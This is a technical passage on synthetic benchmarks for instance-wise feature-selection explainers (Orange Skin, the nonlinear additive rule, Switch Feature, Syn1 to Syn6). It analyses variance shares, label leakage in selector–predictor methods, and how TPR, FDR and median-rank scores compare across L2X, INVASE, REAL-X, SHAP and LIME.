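Each term in the nonlinear additive rule has a different shape. The first is a wave, the second a V, the third a straight line, and the fourth a curve that rises steeply when X4 is strongly negative. Using different shapes is sensible because an explainer that works on squares might still fail on waves. The rule also generates half of the labels in Switch Feature.

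The problem is the coefficient of 100, which lets the wave outweigh the other three terms. At X1 = 0.5, X2 = 1, X3 = 1 and X4 = 0, the wave contributes −84.1 and the other terms contribute 2, 1 and 1. The log-odds are −80.1, so label 0 is practically certain. With X1, X2 and X3 unchanged, X4 would have to fall below −4.4 to make label 1 more likely, which happens less than once in 100,000 draws from a standard normal distribution.

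Variance gives a measure of each term's influence that does not depend on one point. Because the features are independent, the variance of the log-odds is the sum of the variances of the four terms, and each term has a definite share. For the sine term:

1. The average of sin(2X) is zero, because positive and negative values of X cancel, so the variance is the average of sin²(2X).
2. sin²(2X) equals (1 − cos(4X))/2, and the average of cos(4X) for a standard normal X is e^(−8), which is nearly zero. The variance is therefore very close to one half.
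3. Multiplying by −100 multiplies the variance by 10,000, which gives about 4,998.

Among the other terms, 2·|X2| has a variance of 4(1 − 2/π), or about 1.45; X3 has a variance of 1; and the exponential has a variance of e² − e, or about 4.67. The total variance is about 5,005, and the sine term accounts for 99.9% of it.

The labels form stripes along X1. Label 0 is nearly certain when X1 is between 0 and 1.57, label 1 is nearly certain when it is between 1.57 and 3.14, and the pattern is reversed for negative values. X2, X3 and X4 shift the edges of the stripes slightly. X1 alone is enough to predict about 99% of the labels correctly, so a network can gain little accuracy by learning the other three features.

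### Three versions of one rule

Other papers print the rule with different constants, and the differences are large enough to change what the dataset tests. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* gives Syn3 a coefficient of −10 in place of −100. So do Sun and Wang (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, who used the six Syn datasets to check an improved version of INVASE before applying it to robot control. Ellinson and colleagues keep the −10 but also stretch the wave to ten times its length, halve the V and subtract a constant:

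−10·sin(0.2·X7) + |X8| + X9 + e^(−X10) − 2.4

The table compares these with the 2017 regression problem that the rule is based on. The shares in that problem's column exclude its added noise, which has a variance of 1.

| | 2017 regression | 2018 L2X paper | Syn3 with sin(2X) | Syn3 in Hide&Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine term | −2·sin(2X) | −100·sin(2X) | −10·sin(2X) | −10·sin(0.2X) |
| Second term | max(X, 0) | 2·\|X\| | 2·\|X\| | \|X\| |
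| Variance share of the sine term | 25% | 99.86% | 88% | 39% |
| Share of the second term | 4% | 0.03% | 3% | 4% |
| Share of the linear term | 12% | 0.02% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of the exponential term | 58% | 0.09% | 8% | 47% |
| Formula's value when the four features are 0.5, 1, 1 and 0 | 1.3 | −80.1 | −4.4 | −0.4 |

The original rule, with a coefficient of 2 on the sine term, was fairly balanced. Raising the coefficient to 100 made the other three features almost irrelevant. With a coefficient of 10, they visibly affect the label at many points, though the sine term still dominates.

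The version in Hide&Seek, a method from Ellinson and colleagues, is the most even of the three classification rules, and its constants seem deliberately chosen. The averages of |X8| and e^(−X10) add up to 2.45, so subtracting 2.4 centres the log-odds near zero and keeps the classes balanced. The |X8| term is the weakest, at 4%.

In this version, though, the sine term is almost a straight line. A standard normal feature rarely goes beyond ±3, so 0.2·X7 rarely goes beyond ±0.6, and over that range the first term is close to −2·X7. The dataset was meant to include a feature whose effect goes up and down, but this version has two features with nearly linear effects, one with a V-shaped effect and one with an exponential effect.

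*ProtoGate* uses the same first term and the same constant of 2.4, but squares the third feature, which raises that feature's share to 18%. Both papers trace their datasets to the INVASE work. Constants this unusual probably come from a shared source, and shared code seems most likely. If so, some papers that print sin(2X) may have generated their data with sin(0.2X).

The scores don't distinguish between the two versions. In the results that *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* reprints, LASSO found 78.3% of the true features in Syn3. A linear method should find three of the four, because only the V-shaped term has no overall upward or downward trend. If it picks its fourth feature at random from the remaining eight, it will find 78.1% on average, which is very close to the reported figure. But the calculation gives the same result for both versions, because sin(2X) also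 has an overall trend when X is normally distributed.

Chen and colleagues published the code for the 2018 experiments in Jianbo-Lab's *L2X* repository. The package *l2x-synthetic* wraps the part that generates the data, so its data follow the constants in that code, even if a paper gives a different formula. Anyone comparing scores on "the additive dataset" needs to know the constants in the script that made the data.

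### Odds printed as log-odds

A second source of confusion is the exponential that turns log-odds into odds. Several papers write the label probability as 1/(1 + logit) and define "logit" as the exponential of the formula, which is the odds, although "logit" usually means the log-odds. A reader who assumes the usual meaning and puts the exponential into the logistic function will get a rule whose log-odds are never negative, so one label is always at least as likely as the other.

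Sun and Wang include the exponential for Syn1 and Syn2 but not for Syn3. As written, their Syn3 formula can give a negative probability. With X7 = 0.785 and the other true features at zero, the sine term is −10 and the total is −9, so the probability of label 1 is 1/(1 − 9), or −0.125. The omission must be a typo, because no program could draw labels with a negative probability.

The exponential causes a different problem as a prediction target. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) tests a fast method for computing Shapley values on 1,000 samples with 20 features, and one of its numeric targets is e raised to the sum of three squared features minus 4. The target's median is about 0.2, but the largest of 1,000 values is typically in the hundreds of thousands. Its theoretical mean is infinite, because e^(X²) grows faster than the normal density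 shrinks.

Exact Shapley values do not exist on that scale because they start from the average prediction, which is infinite. Any values computed from a sample depend heavily on its few most extreme points. The Orange Skin odds also have an infinite average, for the same reason. This causes no problem for Orange Skin, because the logistic function keeps every prediction between 0 and 1 and the log-odds average zero.

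## Switch Feature: when one feature decides which others count

In Switch Feature, the correct set of features varies from point to point. An explainer has to identify the four features that produced the label and X1, the switch that determines which four they are.

### The rule and its answer key

For each data point, Chen and colleagues draw X1 with equal probability from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3. If X1 came from the one centred at 3, they generate the label from X2 to X5 using the Orange Skin rule. Otherwise, they generate it from X6 to X9 using the nonlinear additive rule. Each data point therefore has five true features, including X1. The other branch's four features are inactive, meaning that they affect the labels of other data points but not this one. X10 is the only noise feature.

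The sign of X1 almost always identifies the branch, because only about one draw in 740 from the distribution centred at 3 falls below zero.

The paper's list of true features contradicts its rule for generating the data. The list swaps the two cases, giving X1 to X5 for points from the distribution centred at −3 and X1 with X6 to X9 for the rest. The mistake is probably in the text and not in the experiment. With five true features, the best possible median rank is 3. If Chen and colleagues had used both the printed rule and the printed list, a perfect explainer would have had a median rank of at least 7, worse than the average of 5.5 from ranking features at random, and they would surely have noticed. Anyone rebuilding the dataset should follow the rule and derive the list from it.

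The additive branch has a second discrepancy, which Ellinson and colleagues found by comparing the L2X and INVASE papers with their published code. Both papers print sin(2X) where the code has sin(0.2X), so the odd constants in later papers come from the code. The L2X code keeps the coefficient of 100, and the sine term still accounts for about 98% of the variance in the additive log-odds. In either version, X6 almost alone determines most of the labels in the additive branch.

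### Syn4 to Syn6

The INVASE versions use a simpler switch, the sign of X11. Like every other feature, X11 is standard normal, so each branch gets half of the data points.

| Dataset | Branch when X11 < 0 | True features | Branch when X11 ≥ 0 | True features | Noise features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | XOR | 3 (X1, X2, X11) | Orange Skin | 5 (X3 to X6, X11) | X7 to X10 |
| Syn5 | XOR | 3 (X1, X2, X11) | Nonlinear additive | 5 (X7 to X10, X11) | X3 to X6 |
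| Syn6 | Orange Skin | 5 (X3 to X6, X11) | Nonlinear additive | 5 (X7 to X10, X11) | X1, X2 |

The change puts many more points near the boundary between the branches. In Syn4 to Syn6, 8% of points have a switch value within 0.1 of zero, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the 2018 dataset. A neural network can only approximate a sudden jump with a steep slope, so it will blend the two rules for some of these points.

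### What a gradient shows at a switch

In the 2018 dataset, X1 makes one branch very likely but never certain, so the exact probability of label 1 is a weighted average, w·A + (1 − w)·B. Here A is the Orange Skin rule's probability, B is the additive rule's, and w is the probability that X1 came from the distribution centred at 3.

1. At X1 = x, the heights of the two bell curves are proportional to e^(−(x−3)²/2) and e^(−(x+3)²/2).
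2. Dividing the first height by the second gives e^(6x), because (x+3)² − (x−3)² = 12x.
3. The two distributions are equally likely, so this ratio is also the odds of the Orange Skin branch. Its log-odds are 6x, and w is the logistic function of 6x.

The slope of w is 6w(1 − w). It is 1.5 at X1 = 0, where the branches are equally likely, but about 0.00000009 at X1 = 3. The slope of the whole prediction is even smaller, because it is the slope of w multiplied by A − B.

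X1 = 3 is a typical value in this dataset. The slope of w exceeds 0.01 for fewer than 3% of points. For the rest, the noise feature's accidental slope could easily be larger, as with the near-zero slopes in XOR. The "Taylor" method multiplies the slope by the feature's value, which at X1 = 3 only triples a negligible number.

For Syn4 to Syn6, the exact rule is a step in X11, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Any gradient a trained network has for X11 comes from how the network smoothed the step.

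### What averaging over the branches shows

Removing a feature gives a very different result. Suppose that for one data point the active branch gives a probability of 0.9 and the inactive branch 0.2. With the switch hidden and everything else known, the two branches are equally likely, so the average prediction is 0.55. Revealing the switch raises it to 0.9, a large change of 0.35 that is the same however far the switch is from its threshold.

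We can compute Shapley values for this point by treating each branch's four features as one unit and assuming that each branch predicts 0.5 on average when its features are unknown.

| Unit | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Switch | 0.175 |
| The active branch's four features together | 0.300 |
| The inactive branch's four features together | −0.075 |

The three Shapley values add up to 0.4, the difference between the prediction of 0.9 and the average of 0.5. The switch gets a quarter of the gap between the two branches, so Shapley values can detect it where gradients can't. But if the two branches gave the same output, the switch's score would be zero, although the answer key would still list the switch.

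The inactive features get a nonzero score, even though the rule doesn't use them for this point. In half of the orders, they become known before the switch does, when the average still includes their branch. Their score is a quarter of what it would be if their branch were the only rule.

That is enough to distort a ranking in the 2018 dataset. In the additive branch, X6 alone usually moves the prediction from about 0.5 to nearly 0 or nearly 1. X6 therefore still has a Shapley value of about ±0.125 when the Orange Skin branch is active. At an Orange Skin point with a prediction of 0.9, the four features that produced the label have Shapley values of only about 0.09 each on average. An explainer that computed Shapley values perfectly would often rank X6 above them, and that ranking would be wrong according to the answer key.

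The choice of reference input also affects the switch's score. In the 2018 dataset, a reference of zero lies exactly between the two distributions, so it has the same effect as averaging. In Syn4 to Syn6, zero belongs to the branch for X11 ≥ 0. Changing X11 from 0.8 to zero leaves the exact rule's prediction unchanged, while changing it from −0.8 to zero switches to the other branch's rule. With a reference of zero, the switch would get a score of zero for half of all data points.

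### Is a switch far from its threshold locally important?

Gradient methods and averaging methods disagree because they define "local" differently. According to Chen and colleagues, gradient methods use an infinitesimal region around the data point, while methods such as SHAP and DeepLIFT use the finite difference between the data point and a reference.

There is a good case for leaving out the switch feature, as the gradient does. In the café example from the introduction, the temperature determines which menu matters. On a 35°C day, one degree more or less makes no difference to the café's profit, so if the owner wants to know which small changes would have altered that day's profit, temperature doesn't belong on the list.

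But if the owner asks why hot chocolate sales made no difference today, the answer is the temperature. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, can determine which scan helps predict whether a patient with chest pain will die. Heart imaging is informative if the result is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. An explanation that lists only the scan leaves out the troponin result that made the scan relevant.

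For methods that select features, the second answer seems right. These methods are meant to match the prediction from all the features, but in the example with branch predictions of 0.9 and 0.2, the active features without the switch give 0.55. As on Orange Skin, though, the benchmark marks gradient saliency wrong even though it correctly measures the effect of small changes in the input.

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* argues for the common requirement that an explainer give similar explanations for similar inputs. An explainer that matches the Syn4 answer key cannot meet this requirement near the threshold. Two points that differ only in X11, at −0.01 and 0.01, are nearly identical, but the key lists X1 and X2 for one and X3 to X6 for the other.

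### How a selector can hide the switch

Selector–predictor methods such as L2X and INVASE can miss the switch for a different reason. Their predictor may be using the switch without ever receiving its value as input. Jethani and colleagues were the first to describe this form of information leakage.

1. The selector receives all eleven features. When X11 is −0.7, the XOR rule applies, so the selector passes on X1 and X2 and blanks out the rest, including X11.
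2. The predictor receives X1, X2 and nine blanks. During training, this pattern of blanks has appeared only when the XOR rule applied.
3. The predictor therefore applies the XOR rule, although it has not seen X11.
4. When X11 is 0.7, the selector passes on X3 to X6 instead, and that pattern tells the predictor to apply the Orange Skin rule.

The predictions are as good as they would be with X11 visible, and each selection has one fewer feature. In Syn4, the average number of selected features falls from four to three. Because INVASE penalizes each selected feature, it favors leaving X11 out.

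Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that, for any rule that branches like a tree with a distinct set of features for each branch, the best solution to the training objective leaves out the features that only determine the branch. A perfectly trained selector would therefore never select the switch feature on Syn4 to Syn6.

The same reasoning permits a much worse behavior, seen in the one-pixel digit test, in which the selector encodes its own prediction in its choice of features. With eleven features, there are 67 ways to select two or fewer, enough to convey a probability to within about one percentage point without using any feature's value. The selector could therefore select fewer features than the three to five needed for an honest selection. In practice, the selectors that Jethani and colleagues trained on these datasets still chose mostly true features, so training does not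 always produce the behavior that, in theory, it rewards.

### The 2026 theorem

The strategy above works only if each branch has its own set of features. If both branches used X2, with high values favoring label 1 in one branch and label 0 in the other, a predictor given only X2 couldn't determine which branch applied.

Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage is possible here too. Their theorem covers any feature whose effect on the label depends only on which of several ranges it falls in. X11 is such a feature because only its sign matters. The proof starts with an honest selector and predictor and makes two changes to them.

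1. The selector stops passing on X11 whenever X11 is negative. When X11 is zero or positive, it passes it on as before.
2. The predictor treats a blank in X11's place as meaning "negative".

Methods such as INVASE blank out a feature by setting it to zero. A normally distributed feature has zero probability of being exactly zero, so a zero reliably marks a blank. Only the sign of X11 affects the label, so blanking out X11 when it is negative leaves the predictions unchanged. It also reduces the penalty by one feature for each of those data points, so the dishonest pair has a lower training loss than the honest one.

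The selector can use this trick for any one of the ranges, and it saves the most by choosing the most likely one. It can therefore reach a miss rate at least as high as that range's probability, which is 50% for Syn4 to Syn6 and would be 90% for a switch that was in one position 90% of the time.

Ellinson and colleagues note that this is an existence result. Training may fail to find the trick, or it may find another that hides the switch more often. In Syn4 to Syn6, the two branches do use different features, so the earlier strategy can hide the switch at every point. The theorem allows a measured miss rate near 50% but doesn't predict one.

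The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the 2018 version, where the exact value of X1 slightly changes the odds of each branch. This makes little difference in practice, because one branch is almost certain for nearly every point.

### Formal definitions of leakage

Two papers from 2024 define leakage in a way that researchers can check. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) calls an explanation "encoding" if the explainer's choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the values shown already give.

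One example is a switch made of three random bits, a, b and c. When c is 1, the label matches a with probability 0.9. When c is 0, it matches b with probability 0.9. An explainer shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, and never shows c. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give label 1 a probability of 0.7, because a matters only half the time. Someone who also knows that the explainer showed a can infer that c is 1, and should give label 1 a probability of 0.9.

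Puli and colleagues used this example to examine ways of scoring explanations when the correct explanation is unknown. ROAR and FRESH rate an explanation as good if the features it leaves out predict the label poorly. Both give the encoding explanation the best possible score, because c and the inactive bit carry no information about the label without the active bit.

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, does better because it uses a separate predictor trained in the same way as REAL-X's, so the predictor gets no information from the pattern of blanks. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding, but this doesn't hold if the explanation can show only one feature. On the three-bit example, the encoding explanation gets an average log-probability of −0.44, compared with −0.69 for always showing c and −0.61 for always showing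 a.

Puli and colleagues also propose a score, STRIPE-X, that always ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. This standard is severe because an explanation that always shows the same useless feature is non-encoding, so it must rank above one that shows the four active features and leaves out only the switch.

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) define two kinds of leakage, one about the label and one about hidden features. They prove that a selector avoids both exactly when its probability of choosing a set of features depends only on the values of those features.

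In Syn4, a selector that chooses X1 and X2 only when X11 is negative breaks the condition, because its choice depends on X11, which is not in the selected set. Adding X11 to the set fixes this. A selector that selects different features in each branch must therefore include the switch feature to avoid leakage.

Oosterhuis and colleagues acknowledge that, under this condition, if the features can take any combination of values, a selector limited to one feature has to choose it without looking at the data. Their own method, SUWR, reveals features step by step. It makes its first choice without seeing any values and bases each later choice only on the values already revealed. On Syn4 to Syn6, it consistently learned to reveal X11 first, which is sensible because X11 determines which other features count. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* uses a similar switch dataset for a related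 task, in which a model acquires features one at a time, but notes that these benchmarks favor instance-wise selectors.

### Do the remedies remove leakage completely?

If REAL-X's selector gives the predictor X1 and X2 but not the switch feature, X11, the predictor has to average over both branches and is less accurate. The selector may still leave out X11 if the penalty for each selected feature is high enough.

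In the three-bit example, showing the active bit and c together raises the average log-probability from −0.44 to −0.33, a gain of about 0.12. If the penalty per feature exceeds this gain, REAL-X's best strategy is to hide the switch at every point. Jethani and colleagues used penalties of 0.05 and 0.1 for REAL-X on Syn4 to Syn6. The threshold is different for those datasets, but there too, a user who sets a high penalty to get very short explanations may lose the switch.

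Oosterhuis and colleagues found other evidence that REAL-X leaks. They built a problem with ten random bits, small enough to approximate the best possible accuracy without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network that selects features as it makes its prediction) all exceeded that limit, which is possible only through leakage. REAL-X's predictor can't learn a code from the selector, but the selector still receives every feature and can choose the ones whose values happen to indicate the right answer.

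Information can leak even in an idealized version of Hide&Seek, although Ellinson and colleagues argue that it can't, because the predictor can't distinguish a randomly drawn replacement from a real value. Their argument treats the set of hidden features as fixed, but the selector chooses that set after seeing the data. Suppose the selector shows X11 when it is positive and replaces it with a random draw when it is negative. A negative value would then always mean that the original was negative, and a positive value would mean that the original was positive two times in three. The predictor could identify the branch 75% of the time, compared with 50% without any information about X11. Hiding the switch would still make the predictor less accurate at identifying the branch, which it didn't with blanks.

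### How often explainers find the switch

Jethani and colleagues (2021), Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024), and Ellinson and colleagues (2026) measured how often explainers include X11 in their selections. The 2026 figures are medians over 20 runs, and the 2024 column covers only Syn4 and Syn5.

| Explainer | 2021 (Syn4, Syn5, Syn6) | 2024 (Syn4, Syn5) | 2026 (Syn4 to Syn6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 41%, 47%, 38% | 56%, 41% | about 51% |
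| L2X | 24%, 31%, 62% | 57%, 51% | about 58% |
| REAL-X | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100% |
| TabNet | – | 99.7%, 98.9% | – |
| SUWR | – | 100%, 100% | – |
| Hide&Seek | – | – | 100% |

X11 is a true feature for every data point, so a method should select it 100% of the time. INVASE and L2X missed it about half of the time in tests by three separate groups.

L2X always selects a fixed number of features, so its results can be compared with random selection. Five features picked at random from eleven would include the switch, X11, 45% of the time, and four would include it 36%. In the 2026 test, L2X selected five features and included the switch 58% of the time, only a little better than chance. In the 2021 test, it selected four on Syn4 and Syn5 and did worse than chance. On Syn6 it selected five, one more than the active branch needs apart from the switch, and its rate rose to 62%.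 Jethani and colleagues explain that nothing discourages L2X from selecting the switch when it can select an extra feature.

INVASE has no free places to fill with the switch, and its objective rewards leaving the switch out. Jethani and colleagues attribute its remaining detections of the switch to incomplete training. Its detection rates also vary a lot. Ellinson and colleagues ran it once on each dataset with features correlated at 0.1, and it selected the switch for only 6% of points on average, far below the 50% that the half-hiding trick would give.

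A control experiment suggests that joint training is the cause. Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which optimizes its selector in the same way as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together. BASE-X found the switch in 35%, 25% and 27% of cases, compared with 100% for REAL-X.

Accuracy can show the leak directly. On Syn4, a perfect predictor that sees every feature is right about 73% of the time, and one that has no information about X11 is right about 67% of the time. INVASE's own predictor reached 71.3%. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same selections to EVAL-X, which can't use the code, accuracy fell to 66.8%. For REAL-X, it fell only from 70.1% to 68.6%. For L2X, EVAL-X was slightly more accurate on Syn4 than L2X's own predictor, so the evidence of a code is weaker there.

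SHAP and LIME don't train a selector, so they can't leak in this way, but they can still fail to select the switch feature, X11. In a separate table based on a single run per dataset, Ellinson and colleagues report that X11 was among the five highest-ranked features for 81% of points with SHAP and 18% with LIME. LIME therefore did much worse than choosing five features at random.

LIME's result probably has the same cause as its trouble with XOR. Its linear model measures a feature's average effect as the other features vary. In Syn4, the average probability is 0.5 in the XOR branch and either 0.44 or 0.56 in the Orange Skin branch, depending on which label the paper calls 1. Changing branches therefore moves the average prediction by only 0.06, even though it can completely change the prediction for a particular point. SHAP also counts the switch's effect once the other features are known,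 and this accounts for nearly all of its effect. SHAP may miss the switch mostly at points where the two branches give similar predictions, since the switch's correct Shapley value there is close to zero.

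## How explainers are scored and what the scores show

The detection rates for the switch feature cover only one of the eleven features. Most papers score the whole explanation instead, and some of these scores don't change when the explanation omits the switch feature.

### Median rank

Chen and colleagues scored explainers by median rank. For each data point, they ranked the features from most to least important according to the explainer, then took the median of the true features' ranks. A perfect explainer puts the m true features in the first m places, so its median rank is (m+1)/2, which is 1.5 for XOR, 2.5 for Orange Skin and the additive dataset, and 3 for Switch Feature.

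When ten features are ranked at random, the median rank of the true features is 5.5 on average, however many true features there are. Reversing an order changes a median rank of r to 11 − r, and an order and its reverse are equally likely, so the two average 5.5.

The median is a strict score on XOR because, with two true features, it is their average position and reaches 1.5 only if they take the first two places. An explainer that ranks one of them first and the other last gets 5.5, no better than chance. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) used the same score for global feature selection on a true/false XOR. In its tests, only the tree-based methods and two versions of the paper's own method reached 1.5.

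When there are more true features, an explainer can misrank some of them without worsening its median rank. If it ranks the five true features of a Switch Feature point 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking. An explainer could put the switch last for every data point and still get a perfect median. Ranks of 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10 also have a median of 3, so an explainer can miss even two of the five true features without a worse score. Both errors would raise the mean rank.

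Leniency also makes perfect scores by chance more common. On average, a random order gets the best possible median for one point in 45 on XOR, one in 30 on Orange Skin and one in 12 on Switch Feature. It ranks all five true features first for only one Switch Feature point in 252.

### True positive rate and false discovery rate

Papers that use Syn1 to Syn6 usually report two percentages. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the true features that the explainer selected. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of the selected features that are not true features for the data point being explained. On the switching datasets, features from an inactive branch therefore count as false discoveries, as noise features do. Ellinson and colleagues calculate both rates for each data point and average them over the dataset.

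If the explainer with ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 selects its top five features, it gets four of the five true ones and one wrong one. Its TPR is 80% and its FDR is 20%, so both rates reflect the error, which did not affect the median rank.

An explainer that never selected the switch feature but was otherwise perfect would still have a TPR of 80% on Syn6 and 73% on Syn4 and Syn5, with an FDR of zero. The omission looks small in these scores because TPR gives the switch no more weight than any other true feature, even though the switch determines which of the others matter.

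An explainer can get a low FDR by selecting very few features, so a low FDR is a good result only if the TPR is also high. When Ellinson and colleagues tried a version of Hide&Seek whose penalty on selected features rose quickly at the start of training, its average FDR was 5%, but it found only 38% of the true features. Some papers combine the two rates into an F1 score, 2PR/(P+R), where P is 1 − FDR and R is the TPR. F1 is high only if the explainer finds most of the true features and adds few wrong ones.

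### How many features to select

SHAP and LIME give every feature a score, so testers have to choose how many of the top features, k, count as selected. L2X needs k before training. Testers usually set k to the number of true features, which gives the method information that someone explaining a real model wouldn't have. On XOR, which has two true features, a correct ranking gets a perfect score with k = 2, but an FDR of 60% with k = 5 and a TPR of 50% with k = 1.

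When k equals the number of true features, a wrong feature is selected for every true one missed, so TPR and FDR always add up to 100% and reporting FDR adds no information beyond TPR.

In Syn4 and Syn5, half the points have three true features and half have five, so no single k is right for every point. With k = 5, even a perfect ranking must include two wrong features for each point that has only three true ones. The FDR is then 40% on those points and zero on the rest, for an average of 20%. With k = 3, the FDR can be zero, but the average TPR can't exceed 80%.

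INVASE, REAL-X and Hide&Seek can avoid this problem because the user sets a penalty for each selected feature instead of fixing the number of features to select. Syn6 is the fairest of the three switching datasets for comparing these methods with those that select a fixed number, because every point has five true features.

### The 2018 comparison

Chen and colleagues ran six explainers on their trained networks: gradient saliency, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP, LIME and L2X. They published the median ranks as box plots, which show the typical value and the spread across data points.

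| Dataset | Best possible median rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1.5 | DeepLIFT, SHAP and L2X did best |
| Orange Skin | 2.5 | All six were near the optimum, with L2X and LIME the most stable |
| Nonlinear additive | 2.5 | L2X did best |
| Switch Feature | 3 | L2X did best |

L2X was best or joint best on XOR, the additive dataset and Switch Feature, but the last two results should be interpreted with care. In the additive dataset, where the sine term dominates, an explainer reaches the optimal median only if its top three features are all true ones, at least two of them weak. L2X may have had an advantage here because Chen and colleagues set its k to four, the true number of features, so during training it had to fill three more places after the dominant feature.

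The Switch Feature result doesn't show that L2X found the switch, because the median rank would be the same even if L2X had missed it. In later tests, L2X selected the switch for only about half of the points. Ranking the switch last didn't worsen the other explainers' scores either. A median above 3 means that at least one of the top three features was wrong, so the other explainers must have made more of these errors than L2X. One likely cause of SHAP's errors is X6, which has a large Shapley value even when its branch is inactive.

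### The 2026 comparison

Ellinson and colleagues compared eight methods on Syn1 to Syn6, using 10,000 points for training and 10,000 for testing. Two of them, random forest and LASSO, are global. For these two and for SHAP, LIME and L2X, k was 2 on Syn1, 4 on Syn2 and Syn3, and 5 on Syn4 to Syn6.

Each cell gives TPR / FDR in percent, as the median of 20 runs. The last three rows are calculations for comparison.

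| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |
| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| REAL-X | 100 / 9 | 100 / 4 | 82 / 1 | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| SHAP | 64 / 36 | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| LIME | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
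| L2X | 30 / 70 | 75 / 25 | 43 / 57 | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |
| Random forest | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 40 | 67 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| LASSO | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 25 | 58 / 55 | 56 / 50 | 60 / 40 |
| *Random choice of k features* | 18 / 82 | 36 / 64 | 36 / 64 | 45 / 64 | 45 / 64 | 45 / 55 |
| *Best fixed list of k features* | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 80 / 40 | 80 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
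| *Perfect ranking, top k features* | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 20 | 100 / 0 |

The random forest's perfect scores on Syn1 to Syn3 confirm that these three datasets don't test instance-wise explanation.

A forest can solve XOR even though a tree has no good first cut. This forest had 100 trees, each with up to five levels of cuts. When a tree happens to cut on X1, a cut on X2 further down improves its predictions, and these gains add up over many trees. The method depends on such chance cuts, which become rarer as noise features are added. In the results that *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* reprints from the INVASE paper, a decision tree found both true features of Syn1 among 11 features but only half of them among 100.

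LIME's 19% on Syn1 is about what random selection would give, since two features out of eleven is 18%. LASSO's 0% is also consistent with chance, because a global method that picks two features at random misses both true ones 65% of the time. The median of many runs would therefore be 0%, even though the mean is 18%. In the reprinted results, LASSO scored 19%.

### Instance-wise methods against a fixed list

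For the switching datasets, the best fixed list of features is a better baseline than random selection, which is too easy to beat. An instance-wise method should outperform any list that stays the same for every data point. On Syn6, any list made up of the switch and four of X3 to X10 scores 60 / 40. The random forest and LASSO both got that score, and LIME and L2X did worse.

LIME's score on Syn6 suggests that it couldn't distinguish the two branches. An explainer that picks its features from X3 to X10 without regard to the active branch gets half of them right. If it also picked the switch for about 18% of points, as LIME did on average across the switching datasets, its TPR would be about 52%, close to LIME's actual 51%.

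SHAP clearly beats the fixed list on Syn6, but not on Syn4 and Syn5, where its TPR is 6 to 8 percentage points lower and its FDR only 2 points lower. The forest also scores worse than the best list on Syn4 and Syn5. On Syn4, its TPR of 67% and FDR of 40% are exactly the scores for listing the switch and the four Orange Skin features. Replacing two of those four with the XOR pair would raise the TPR to 80% and leave the FDR at 40%.

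INVASE has a lower TPR than Hide&Seek on Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6 because it doesn't always select X11, the switch feature. When Ellinson and colleagues added X11 to INVASE's selections wherever it was missing, INVASE's TPR rose to at least 99.8% on all three datasets, so it had already found almost all the other relevant features. Its lower TPRs on the three datasets should therefore count as a single weakness.

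TPR can vary even when the rate of missing the switch doesn't. Leaving out the switch for half of the points lowers TPR by 10 percentage points if those points have five true features, but by 17 if they have three. INVASE's shortfalls on Syn4 and Syn5 are close to these two figures.

### Did the fixed k cause the poor scores?

Because k = 5 makes some false discoveries unavoidable on Syn4 and Syn5, Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test for SHAP, LIME and L2X with smaller values of k. The Syn4 results are below, again as TPR / FDR, with calculated scores for a perfect ranking and a random one.

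| k | Perfect ranking | SHAP | LIME | L2X | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 / 20 | 72 / 38 | 54 / 51 | 44 / 65 | 45 / 64 |
| 4 | 90 / 12.5 | 60 / 35 | 40 / 50 | 36 / 65 | 36 / 64 |
| 3 | 80 / 0 | 46 / 34 | 30 / 50 | 27 / 65 | 27 / 64 |

Reducing k from 5 to 3 lowers the FDR of a perfect ranking by 20 percentage points, but it lowers SHAP's by only 4 and barely changes LIME's and L2X's. The fixed k puts these methods at a disadvantage, but most of their errors have other causes. L2X's scores are practically the same as those of random selection at every k.

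### Why L2X scored 100% in one paper and 30% in another

L2X's low scores are surprising because it was among the best methods on XOR in the paper that introduced it. Yoon and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, also found that L2X scored 100% on Syn1. The table shows Yoon and colleagues' L2X results, as reprinted in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, next to two sets of results from Ellinson and colleagues. The last column comes from a single run per dataset.

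| Dataset | 2019 results | 2026, 10,000 training points | 2026, 1,000,000 training points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 70 | 100 / 0 |
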